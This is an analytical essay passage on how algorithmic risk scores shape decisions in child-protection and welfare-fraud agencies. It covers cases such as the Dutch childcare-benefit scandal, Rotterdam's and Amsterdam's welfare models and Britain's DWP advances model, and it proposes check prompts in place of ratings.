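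A child died in Mie prefecture, Japan, after an AI tool had given a low score for taking the child into temporary custody. This sequence doesn't show that the score influenced the decision, let alone caused the death. Officials might have decided against custody before they saw the score, or for unrelated reasons. An inquiry would have to establish when they saw it, what else they knew, whether anyone had argued for custody, and whether the tool predicted danger to the child or only what officials had decided in similar cases.

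### Why workers might defer in one place and not in another

Staff in the two American counties can disagree with the score more easily because they have the caller's account, which contains details that neither model can use, and can open the records themselves. A police officer using VioGén may have less to compare with the score, because it is produced from the victim's answers. If the victim leaves out a threat because she is afraid or the question is unclear, it may be missing from both the score and the officer's file. The officer would then have to notice how she behaves or ask something that isn't on the form.

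Colleagues probably help as well. In Douglas County, a team must agree on a decision, and one uneasy caseworker was enough to reopen a case. Allegheny's staff check their doubts with colleagues sitting nearby. Discussion isn't a reliable safeguard, since pairs did no better than individuals in Skitka's flight experiment. But those students were watching the same instruments, whereas caseworkers may bring different knowledge of families, local services and the law.

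The effort it takes to disagree with a score also matters, and so does which decision requires that effort. In Allegheny, staff need a supervisor's approval to close a referral with a very high score, but they need no special approval to investigate one with a low score. In Spain, a low score stands unless an officer raises it, and raising it commits police time that other cases need. Staff who take the easiest course will therefore tend to investigate too many families in Allegheny and may leave victims without protection in Spain.

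Some of the pressure to follow a score is less formal. A team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a referral "because of the score", though the tool didn't require any particular decision. Kawakami and colleagues found that organizational pressures affected how far Allegheny's workers relied on the tool, regardless of how accurate they thought it was. Making up for a tool's faults also takes time. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, spent two years observing an agency where caseworkers collected the data for its algorithms and then did extra work to repair the problems the algorithms caused. A worker with too many cases may accept a doubtful score because she has no time to question it.

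None of these studies isolates the effect of a single condition, because the places differ in their staff, laws and tools, and in how closely researchers could observe them. Allegheny and Douglas counties both gave outside researchers access, and workers at agencies that do so may also feel freer to disagree with a score than workers elsewhere.

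## What happened when welfare agencies flagged people for investigation?

Staff in Allegheny and Douglas counties could question a score because a caller had already given them information about the child. Officials in benefits agencies often start with little more than the flag. They write to the claimant, who then has to show that the claim is valid. Auditors, regulators and journalists have examined several systems that flag claimants in the Netherlands and Britain, and much of the harm to innocent people came from what officials did after the software flagged them.

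### The case for checking only some claims

The *Report on Accounts* (2026) from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, shows that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion in 2025–26, or 3.2 percent of its spending on benefits and pensions. The department attributes £6.8 billion of this to suspected fraud, £2.0 billion to claimants' mistakes and £1.1 billion to officials' mistakes. In Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, the overpayment rate was 8.5 percent, down from 9.7 percent a year earlier.

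Checking everyone would hurt people too. New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance on their first payment to cover bills until it arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, explains that every claimant once had to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance. The department now typically pays unflagged requests the same day and flagged requests the next day if an official approves them. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, so checking everyone again would delay money for many people who need it quickly. But early checks can help the person checked by preventing an overpayment that would become a debt.

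Under a targeted system, most honest claimants face fewer checks, but the honest claimants whom the software flags face more, and they may be the same kinds of people every time.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

About 583,000 Dutch households were receiving childcare benefit when the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the tax authority ran it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority used a model to score applications by their risk of containing inaccuracies. Applications with high scores went to an official for a manual check.

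The model used nationality as an input. It also gave people with low incomes a higher score from at least March 2016, NL Times reported. Being on the tax authority's secret blacklist also raised a person's score, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The blacklist mixed credible signs of fraud with unsubstantiated ones, and people on it could not find out why they were listed or defend themselves. An old, unproven suspicion could therefore raise the score on a family's next application.

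Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the officials who did the checks received no explanation of the score. Parents had to prove they were entitled to the money, often without knowing what the official doubted. Until 2019, the tax authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who couldn't document part of her own contribution to the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. Parents who had asked to change an existing claim had some protection, because they continued to receive the old amount until the official had finished the check.

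A parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that the tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Amnesty International describes evictions, divorces and mental illness among the families. The tax authority stopped using the model in July 2020, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports that the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the childcare-benefit data and the finance ministry €3.7 million over the blacklist.

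The risk model was one of several ways the tax authority selected people. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, has published odds ratios comparing parents of foreign descent with other parents. The ratio for selection by the risk model was 8.39 in 2014 and 5.74 in 2018. An odds ratio of 5.74 is often misread as "5.74 times as likely". If the model selected one in twenty of the other parents, that ratio would mean it selected nearly one in four parents of foreign descent. The highest ratio, 16.10, was for CAF, a team that investigated whole childcare agencies along with the parents who used them, and better software would not have stopped it. The ratios don't separate the effect of nationality from that of low income or other differences between the groups.

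### From inaccuracy to fraud

The Dutch model estimated the risk of an inaccuracy, such as a wrong number of childcare hours. The parents ended up accused of fraud, though no single decision turned the risk of an inaccuracy into an accusation of fraud.

Suppose the model flags a mother's application because she has a low income and has just changed childminders, but the official sees only that the application is high-risk. He doesn't know what to check, so he asks for everything, including contracts, invoices, bank statements and proof of her working hours. If he knew why it was flagged, he could check the new contract and close the file.

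A search like this has no natural end. When each document is in order, the official has learned only that the problem, if there is one, must be somewhere else. The more he asks for, the more likely he is to find a flaw in an honest family's papers. If each document has a 3 percent chance of containing a harmless mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of finding at least one among $n$ documents is

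$$1 - 0.97^n$$

The chance is 14 percent for five documents and 46 percent for twenty. The 3 percent figure is invented, but with any figure above zero, the chance rises as more documents are searched.

The mother doesn't know what evidence the official needs, so she may send a thick file that leaves out the one invoice the official wants. Because she has to prove her entitlement, the missing invoice counts against her, whether she hid it, lost it or never received one. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a small gap could also produce a very large debt, and a large debt looks more like fraud than a small one does.

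In the last step, the tax authority classed some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Equinet's figures show that parents of foreign descent were heavily overrepresented here too, with an odds ratio of 6.99 in 2014 and 5.08 in 2018. Officials, not the software, judged the parents' intentions, after a search that the software had started.

### Rotterdam and the records of past investigations

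Rotterdam had about 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated some of them each year. From 2017 it used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to help choose whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and found that it took 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. City officials saw each person's risk score when choosing whom to investigate. The model ranked a woman called Imane as high-risk, according to a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center. She had to convince two investigators of her innocence or risk losing the money she used for rent and food.

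In 2021, government-backed auditors found that citizens couldn't tell whether Rotterdam's algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city paused the model that year, though van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes date its end to 2023, after the Lighthouse Reports investigation, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*. The city told reporters it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

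The model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations, according to PS News (2023). Those records contained what investigators had found among the people they had chosen to investigate, which can start a feedback loop. Amnesty International describes such a loop in the childcare-benefit model, which adjusted itself over time without meaningful human oversight and flagged non-Dutch nationals more often.

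However, investigating one group more often than another doesn't by itself create a feedback loop. Suppose officials check 400 people in one neighbourhood and 100 in another of the same size, choosing them at random and looking equally hard at each. If the true error rate is 10 percent in both places, they will find 40 errors in the first and 10 in the second, and a model trained only on the people they checked will correctly estimate the same rate for both. If the developers also include everyone who wasn't checked and record them as having no errors, the first neighbourhood will seem to have four times as many errors as the second.

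A loop can also start when officials look harder at one group. If they ask for twenty documents per file in one neighbourhood and five in another, the invented 3 percent rate from above would produce findings in 46 percent of honest files in the first and 14 percent in the second. The next model trained on those findings would rate the first neighbourhood about three times as risky, and the agency would send more investigators there. Searching without limit therefore harms the people under investigation and corrupts the evidence about whom to investigate next. Rotterdam's training data alone can't show how far this happened there, because that depends on how evenly the investigators worked.

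### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer model

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it developed Smart Check, a model for new social assistance applications. According to an article by the newspaper Trouw on the Pulitzer Center's site, the city's stated aim was to protect vulnerable people rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Checking an application before paying any money avoids the kind of debt that ruined Dutch parents.

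Amsterdam's Smart Check model, described in the city's public register of algorithms, used 15 data points, compared with Rotterdam's 315. It learned from historical data which applications had needed further investigation, and an employee of the city's enforcement department checked the applications it flagged. The city also consulted its Participation Council, which represents people on benefits. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research site for the city, the council objected to the use of personal data and named variables that could lead to discrimination, and the developers made changes before the pilot began in 2023.

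The developers looked for bias before launch and tried to correct it by reweighting, or counting some past cases more heavily than others when fitting the model. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary by the technology speaker Mark, describes how the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women. One possible reason is that a correction fitted to old cases doesn't carry over to new applicants. If so, an agency can't determine whether a model is fair just by testing it on historical data before launch.

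People close to Amsterdam's pilot disagreed about it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the early findings vindicated the approach, according to a second article on the Pulitzer Center's site. The city's research site also describes the results as positive on the measures the team had chosen. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, was shocked when he heard of the plan to score every application. The city council shared many of the Participation Council's concerns, and Amsterdam dropped the project.

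Both views of the pilot can be right. A model can meet its developers' targets and still treat some groups unfairly. People on benefits may also reasonably object to a fair model if they don't want the city to score them at all. Amsterdam's safeguards did work in one respect, because the city had announced a limited pilot, measured bias as it ran, and then stopped it.

### Hidden flags in Britain

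Since May 2022, the DWP has used a model to flag requests for Universal Credit advances. As of October 2025, it was the department's only machine-learning model in use against fraud and error, with four others in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). When the model rates a request as high-risk, an official reviews the available information and approves or refuses the request.

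These officials don't see a risk rating, and the department doesn't tell them that the model chose the case. The department also mixes in a random selection of requests that the model rated low-risk, so a DWP official shouldn't be able to tell whether a request is high-risk. The Dutch official, by contrast, knew that an application was high-risk but not why, which is enough to arouse suspicion without indicating what to look for.

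The department hasn't published a comparison of how officials decide with and without these precautions, so their effect is unknown. Officials may still suspect every case that reaches them, particularly if few are random, and the department doesn't disclose what share are. But its fairness figures are indirect evidence that officials don't simply confirm the model's choices. In a fairness assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the Department for Work and Pensions (2025) compared how often the model referred people from different groups and how often officials then refused their requests.

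| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that an official refuses a referred request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but officials refused a much smaller share of the older group's referred requests. If officials had treated a referral as proof, the refusal rates would have been about the same. People over 65 were 49 times as likely to be referred, though they made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

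The row for non-UK nationals does not show that the model treats them and UK nationals alike, even though officials refused about the same share of referred requests from each group. If the model refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, and the same share of referrals is unfounded in both groups, then non-UK nationals also have 2.27 times as many unfounded referrals per request. The department plans to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, though it sees only minimal concerns of discrimination.

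The IMA monitors the rights of European citizens in Britain after Brexit. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that it closed its inquiry in August 2026 because the DWP had assured it that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. That assurance can be true even though the model refers non-UK nationals more often, because the risk factors it does use may be more common among them. Outsiders can't check because the details are classified.

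Another published figure is that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraudulent requests as a random sample. The department describes this sample as a combination, "in equal proportions", of requests that the model rated high-risk and low-risk. If that means half of each, the figure is impossible. Let $h$ be the share of high-risk requests that officials refuse and $l$ the share of low-risk ones. The comparison would then be

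$$\frac{h}{(h+l)/2} = \frac{2h}{h+l} \le 2$$

The department may instead have sampled the same percentage of each group, which would make the sample resemble requests as a whole and allow a ratio of 2.9. The published description doesn't make clear which method it used.

Even if the ratio is right, the direct savings are small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, puts them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says the model scores nearly a million requests a year, so officials refused roughly one in 400 because of it. The estimated cost of fraud and error in advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25, but Schofield credits most of the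 improvement to the department's controls as a whole. Judging whether the model is worth its burden requires knowing how many honest claimants it refers for each refusal, and the department withholds the scale of its use.

### Reviews of people already on benefits

A much larger British programme, the department's Targeted Case Reviews, re-examines more than a million existing Universal Credit awards a year and gives claimants 14 days to produce evidence, sometimes including documents that are years old, according to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*. Many claimants don't understand why they are under review. These complaints come from the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that also found payment errors in only 21 percent of reviews.

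The department is now testing a machine-learning model to choose claims for these reviews, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports. It says that the reviews have saved £1.7 billion, that staff will make every decision, and that some selection criteria must stay secret so that people can't evade them. Reviewers find no error in 79 percent of the claims they check, and better selection could spare some of those claimants a review. But it wouldn't help the people still selected understand what they have to prove. The Administrative Fairness Lab has asked for clearer reasons, narrower requests for evidence and no more than one review per person per year.

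HMRC, the British tax authority that pays Child Benefit, matched its records against airline data to find people who had left the country for more than 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* compares a 2024 pilot with the first full rollout in August 2025. For the rollout, HMRC dropped a safeguard, an early check of its own payroll records, which can show that someone is still working in Britain. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, more than 8,000 of whom turned out to be eligible. They had received no warning, and many had to complete a long questionnaire to get their payments restored.

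The rollout saved an estimated £60 million, so the data match found people who shouldn't have been paid. But the auditors attribute much of the rise in wrongful suspensions to the missing payroll check. HMRC restored the check within weeks, and since March 2026 it has given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it stops payments. A before-and-after comparison supports the payroll check, but there is none for the DWP's hidden flags. The check also works without changing the model, because the agency looks in its own records before it asks the claimant for anything.

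More flags will follow from a notice the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) issued in October 2026, its first requiring banks to identify accounts that suggest undeclared savings or long stays abroad. The department's announcement, *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, states that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing", but opens by putting "benefits cheats" on notice. An official who has read both statements will have to decide which one describes each flagged person. In February, the MPs on the Public Accounts Committee had asked the department to report every year on how often it uses its new powers and with what effect (*DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*).

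The Dutch data protection authority complained that "very little has changed" since the childcare-benefit scandal, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline in NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

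Searching for claimants' mistakes can distract an agency from its own mistakes. The Public Accounts Committee found that the DWP's work on the causes of fraud and error had concentrated on claimants rather than officials. The department had wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid, partly because its guidance was flawed, and it pursued some of them for debts. Since 2018–19, the auditors have also objected that the department blames claimants for not declaring other benefits that already appear in its records. In 2025–26, officials underpaid people by an estimated £1.2 billion, and claimants missed out on a further £3.7 billion through their own mistakes. The advances model and the bank checks are used only to find people who may be getting too much.

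## How can a system point to something to check without labelling a person?

Dutch officials checking childcare-benefit applications knew that software had rated a family as high-risk, but they didn't know why. An agency can instead have the software leave out the rating and point to something in the file to check. There seems to be no published field trial comparing these prompts with risk scores in a child-protection or benefits agency. The evidence comes from interviews with child-welfare workers and from experiments on other tasks.

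### Ratings and check prompts

A system can point to a gap in the agency's records, such as "No visit to the two-year-old is on file since March." A worker can find out within minutes whether this is true, and she knows what to do if it is. A rating such as "High risk, 18 of 20" describes a person, and she can't go out and verify it. It estimates the chance that something will happen in the next two years, so the score isn't necessarily wrong if it never happens.

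Prompts like this can point to a missing fact, such as the name of the boyfriend in Daniel's home, or to a contradiction between two records. They can also point to a change over time, such as a child who never missed school before September and has been absent nine days since. Other prompts can be about the agency's own work, such as an overdue visit or a kind of support that nobody has offered. If Daniel's mother works nights and the file contains no offer of night-time childcare, the team should know that before it judges her for leaving him in charge.

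Software can find many of these problems without predicting anything. It finds an overdue visit by comparing two dates, and a rise in absences by counting. Contradictions are harder to find, because the software often has to interpret a caseworker's notes and will sometimes misread them. Contradictions may be common. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* uses records of about 2,000 cases in Washington State, where caseworkers filled in a risk assessment form and also wrote notes. In 31.5 percent of the cases whose notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no such risk. Some of these mismatches have innocent explanations, such as a danger that had passed before the caseworker filled in the form, so a contradiction is only a reason to ask the caseworker about the difference.

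### One flag rewritten as three prompts

In a second invented case, a neighbour reports shouting at night from the flat where four-year-old Ruby lives with her mother. The dashboard shows a red banner that reads "High risk, 18 of 20". The score is high mainly because of four earlier referrals. The banner gives the team a reason to worry but nothing specific to check. An agency could draw three check prompts from the same file.

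| Check prompt | What the worker does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All four earlier referrals concern the father. A court order of 9 July bars him from the home, and the grandmother moved in that month (visit notes, 14 August). Has he been back? The mother, the grandmother or the caller may know. | Calls the neighbour back and asks the family | Who was shouting, and whether Ruby is in danger |
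| The visit notes of 14 August mention a bedroom window that doesn't close. The safety form of the same day lists no hazards. A look at the window or a repair receipt would settle this. | Asks the caseworker who visited, or looks at the window | Whether the mother or the landlord is responsible |
| On 14 August the agency promised to refer the mother to a counsellor. No referral is on file as of 6 October. Did anyone send it? | Checks, and sends the referral if nobody has | Whether she still wants counselling, and whether it would help |

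None of the prompts rates Ruby's mother. One shows that the history behind the score may concern a man who has left, and another is about the agency's own broken promise. The team still has to decide whether to investigate the shouting. Even if it settles all three questions, Ruby could still be in danger from something nobody has recorded, so the team has to read the neighbour's account as carefully as it would without the prompts. A referral with no prompts doesn't mean the family is safe either.

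A prompt's wording matters as much as its topic. "Mother has not engaged with counselling" might describe the same empty entry in the file as the third prompt, but it blames the mother. This is a real danger in child welfare. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* found that, in the Washington records, a parent's cooperation with the agency had the highest odds ratio of any item for predicting the overall risk rating. A mother who never hears from the counsellor could easily look uncooperative.

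### Sources, answers and protective facts

Each prompt about Ruby gives the source and date of its facts so that a worker can open the original record. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed call screeners in Allegheny County sketches of possible screens, and the screeners explained why they would need this information. One sketch listed "the mother's fourth referral" as a risk factor, and a screener immediately wanted to know what the reports contained, because all four might be about one incident.

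A prompt should also state what would settle the question, so that the caseworker knows when to stop looking. The Dutch officials' requests for documents had no such end point. This requirement also helps distinguish check prompts from ratings. No document or visit could settle "Is the mother coping?", so it is a rating phrased as a question.

The prompt should also include the facts that make a child safer. Ruby's first prompt would be misleading if it mentioned the four referrals but left out the court order and the grandmother. In Washington, a caseworker might enter a high rating on the form because abuse had occurred, but explain in the notes that the other parent had since acted to protect the child. Software that uses only the form would miss that explanation. The same fact can also suggest either more or less risk. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that a parent's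 use of mental health services shouldn't automatically count against the family, since keeping up with treatment may be a good sign.

### How labels persist, and how to let a prompt expire

In 2019, Allegheny County planned to use a predictive model to offer voluntary support to families with newborns. In a draft review of the plan, *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, the technology policy researcher Veale (2019) recommended that the software replace any score too low to qualify a family for a service with the word "Ineligible". He also wanted the county to delete the other scores once no procedure needed them, because families might fear a "black mark" on their file. If a later worker needed to know which families to contact again, a simple marker would be enough, since the difference between a 15 and a 20 would probably not change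 what the worker did.

Even if the county deletes a family's score, Veale points out that anyone with a saved copy of the model and the family's data could calculate it again. A neighbour who knew that a mother was receiving the targeted support could also infer that she had a high score, because the county planned to offer the support to 240 families a year at a hospital with about 6,000 births. Veale therefore suggested a public and legally binding limit on how the county could use the model.

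A label can also persist through the actions taken because of it. If a score leads to an investigation, the investigation becomes part of the family's history. Most of the child-protection models described so far rely on history, so the next score may be higher even if the investigator found nothing. Prompts would have a similar effect if each one left a line such as "possible unknown male in home" on the file.

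To avoid this, the agency can record the answer and drop the prompt. When a worker sees that the landlord has repaired Ruby's window, she enters that as a dated fact, and the prompt disappears. If nobody answers by the deadline, the prompt should go to a supervisor as unfinished work instead of staying on the family's file as an unresolved concern. The agency must still keep some record of the prompt, because an inquiry into a child's death would need to know what the worker had seen, but it can keep that record in a separate log that caseworkers can't open and no model uses. Veale allows a similar exception for scores that researchers need.

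Families should be able to see prompts and answer them. Veale recommended that the county explain on request why it had offered someone a service, show people the data it had used about them, and tell them that they could ask. But he warned against relying too heavily on explanations, since they would require women who had just given birth to make sense of a complicated system. A prompt is easier to answer, because Ruby's mother can explain that the landlord fixed the window in September without understanding a statistical model. An agency has to withhold some details, such as the identity of a caller, or a planned visit when advance warning could put a child at risk, but it can still show the family the rest.

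### What child-welfare workers thought of similar designs

Kawakami and colleagues discussed ten design ideas with 12 screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County, though not everyone saw every idea. Several of the ideas resemble check prompts. Six of eight workers liked a screen that listed facts the model had used next to facts it couldn't use. Six of seven saw at least some use in a list of facts they might have overlooked, but all seven said its usefulness would depend on how much detail the screen gave. Eight workers saw a design that let them add facts to the calculation or remove them, and all eight thought it would help.

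Workers preferred a list of what was unusual about a case, such as a referral that named no perpetrator, to a curve showing the statistical uncertainty of the score. A supervisor was unimpressed by that example, because anyone who read the referral would notice the omission. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems whose services came from another county. The tool had no record of those services and gave a low score, but the agency had to investigate. A prompt about services elsewhere could have been useful there. A prompt is most useful when it contains something the worker wouldn't find by reading what she already has.

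Opinions were split on showing the outcomes of similar past cases. Six of nine workers expected this to be at least somewhat useful, but one supervisor objected: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." Screeners in another county objected to a similar display in *Sibyl* (2021), a project to make risk scores easier to use. They said their profession discourages deciding one case by comparing it with others, because this can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. The researchers dropped the display from their formal user study, although county officials thought it could help them investigate strange predictions afterwards.

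The Sibyl researchers' observations in Colorado support more specific messages. According to MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, the researchers watched teams handle cases in about ten minutes each and spend most of that time on risk factors. This led them to develop a screen with details of the individual case, though the screen was still a way to explain a score.

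These studies show what workers say they want, which may differ from what they would use. Kawakami and colleagues didn't build working versions of their designs or test whether the designs improved decisions, and their participants all came from one office. Saxena and Guha come closer to real practice in their case study of a simple tool that helped caseworkers think about how trauma affects a family. They argue that algorithms should support how people reach decisions instead of predicting outcomes, and they report that this tool led to better results for families. But the agency had also invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly, and a case study can't separate the tool's effect from the investment's.

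### Tests of questions and of evidence for and against

A question may make people think harder than an answer does. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether divisive statements were logically sound. Some got an explanation of the AI's verdict, some got questions made from the same information, and others got no help. For a claim that generalizes from one example, the explanation might be "one case doesn't prove a rule" and the question "If it happened once, does it always happen?" People who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than either of the other groups.

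The AI in this experiment was always right, so the result doesn't show what happens when a question is based on a mistake. People may be less likely to notice a false premise in a question than to reject a wrong answer. For example, "Has the father been back?" assumes that he left. The participants also had everything they needed on the screen, whereas a caseworker often has to call or visit someone to find out.

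In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes, more ambitiously, that systems should help people test several explanations themselves. Most current tools give an answer and then justify it, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". In Miller's design, the user chooses the hypotheses and the system shows the evidence for and against each. In Ruby's case, the caseworker could test whether the father has come back, the mother was arguing on the phone, or the neighbour has a grudge. The court order counts against the first explanation, and an earlier complaint from the same neighbour would support the third.

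*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of possible skin cancers. It measures how strongly a piece of evidence $e$ supports a hypothesis $h$ with the weight of evidence:

$$w = \log\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

The weight is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and negative if it is less likely. If accounts like the one Daniel's teacher gave were seven times as common among children in danger as among other children, the teacher's account would have a weight of the natural log of 7, or about 1.9.

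Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested several designs on 290 people in Britain. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether some of them shared a given theme. A control group worked alone. Others got recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, some with added explanations or tools for exploring alternatives, and a final group got evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy was similar in all the groups, so Benk and Miller looked at how much evidence people wanted before they accepted a theme. They used two measures from signal detection theory:

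$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of real themes that a person accepts, $F$ is the share of false ones, and $Z$ converts a share into units of standard deviation. The measure $d'$ shows how well a person can tell real themes from false ones, and $c$ is higher for people who want more evidence before accepting a theme.

All three groups that got recommendations had a lower $c$ than the control group. The drop was 0.19 with a recommendation alone and 0.34 when it came with an explanation. For example, someone with a $d'$ of 1 and a $c$ of 0.5 accepts half of the real themes and 16 percent of the false ones. A drop of 0.34 in $c$ would raise these shares to 63 and 25 percent. If the same thing happened in casework, teams with recommendations would find more children in danger but also investigate more families needlessly, and a measure of overall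 accuracy might not reveal the change.

People who saw only evidence had a $c$ 0.09 lower than the control group's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Benk and Miller conclude that this design keeps people's standards stable. However, the estimate is so imprecise that the true drop could be as large as the one from a plain recommendation. The evidence-only group also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation, and a slowdown like that would be considerable for a team with fifteen minutes per referral.

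Miller helped test his own proposal, and another test was less favourable. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that evidence for and against the options did not significantly improve decisions, partly because participants engaged little with it. Long lists of evidence may be too much work for busy people. A prompt with one question and one way to answer it takes less effort, but that advantage is untested in casework.

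### Hidden scores and lost information

If an agency shows prompts only for families who score 17 or more, workers will soon learn that a prompt means "high risk", so the prompts disguise the score rather than replace it. Applying the same rules to every case, whatever its score, solves this. Even then, families with long files will get more prompts, because more documents contain more harmless discrepancies, and workers could start to treat the number of prompts as a rating. Limiting prompts to questions that could change the current decision would help, though deciding how many a worker should see is a separate problem.

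A list of weighted evidence can also contain a risk score. If the pieces of evidence are independent, adding their weights to the log of the starting odds gives the log odds of the hypothesis. Anyone can therefore work out a risk score from a screen that lists weights for and against "this child is in danger". Hypotheses about particular events, such as the father's return, avoid much of this problem.

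More seriously, prompts can lose information that a score would keep. Suppose a family's history contains ten independent facts, each 1.3 times as common among children who come to harm. None would justify a prompt on its own, but together they multiply the odds by $1.3^{10}$, or almost 14, and raise a 2 percent chance of harm to 22 percent. People are bad at adding up many weak signals, and this is where a statistical model helps most. The larger Colorado trial's results are a reason to take this loss seriously.

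An agency could keep some of this information by using a score to choose which open cases a supervisor reviews, then showing the supervisor prompts but not the score. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions already hides its model's ratings from officials. Choosing cases by score is still a form of flagging, and the agency should tell families about it. It makes more sense when a supervisor must choose among thousands of open cases than when a screening team already discusses every referral. Miller similarly concedes that recommendations may be the best way to improve decisions at scale.

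Prompts could also extend surveillance. A prompt about a missing fact can lead workers to collect more data, and "Who is the boyfriend?" can turn into a search of his police record, earlier relationships and debts. Veale recommended that Allegheny County monitor whether its scoring led it to gather more data about the families it selected, and an agency that uses prompts should monitor their effect in the same way. Prompts about overdue visits and unoffered support need little new information about the family. For other prompts, the agency can require workers to explain how the answer would affect the decision before they look for it. This doesn't fully resolve the objection, because software that searches for contradictions has to read notes that previously only a few people might have opened.

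### The case against prediction in child welfare

Some people object to predicting what families will do, however carefully an agency words the result. Researchers have more often asked people what worries them about current tools than whether agencies should use such tools at all. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Holstein, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) held seven workshops to ask whether agencies should use such tools. The 35 participants either worked in child welfare or had been directly affected by it.

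The moral objection is that an investigation uses state power against a particular family, which should have to answer only for its own conduct, but a score depends partly on what happened to other families with similar records. The supervisor who refused to care about similar cases was making this point about a display, but it also applies to the model. Veale would allow prediction for voluntary support but wanted the county to pledge never to use its newborn model to start investigations.

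Defenders of prediction can reply that nobody can screen referrals without it. A team that closes Daniel's referral is predicting that he will be safe, based on its members' memories of other families. Outsiders can at least measure a written model's errors. This is a strong argument that agencies can't stop predicting altogether, but it doesn't make the two kinds of prediction equal. The team starts from what the teacher reported this week, which the mother can dispute, whereas the Colorado model leaves out that report and uses a history she can no longer change.

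Another objection, made by Saxena and Guha, is that risk models focus on the characteristics of individual clients and draw attention away from social problems such as poverty. A prompt about childcare that hasn't been offered partly answers this, as would a score that an agency used only to offer help. But if the county has no night-time childcare, neither will provide it, and money spent on software isn't available for services.

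People also disagree about how far prediction should reach. According to Veale, about 65 percent of the children who died in Allegheny County, mostly babies and toddlers, had never been the subject of a referral. A tool that scores referrals can't help children who are never referred. Supporters of prediction see this as a reason to score families at birth, before anyone has reported them. Opponents object that prediction leads to scoring every family, since an agency can't otherwise find every child in danger. Veale urged the county to keep looking for ways to reach families without algorithms.

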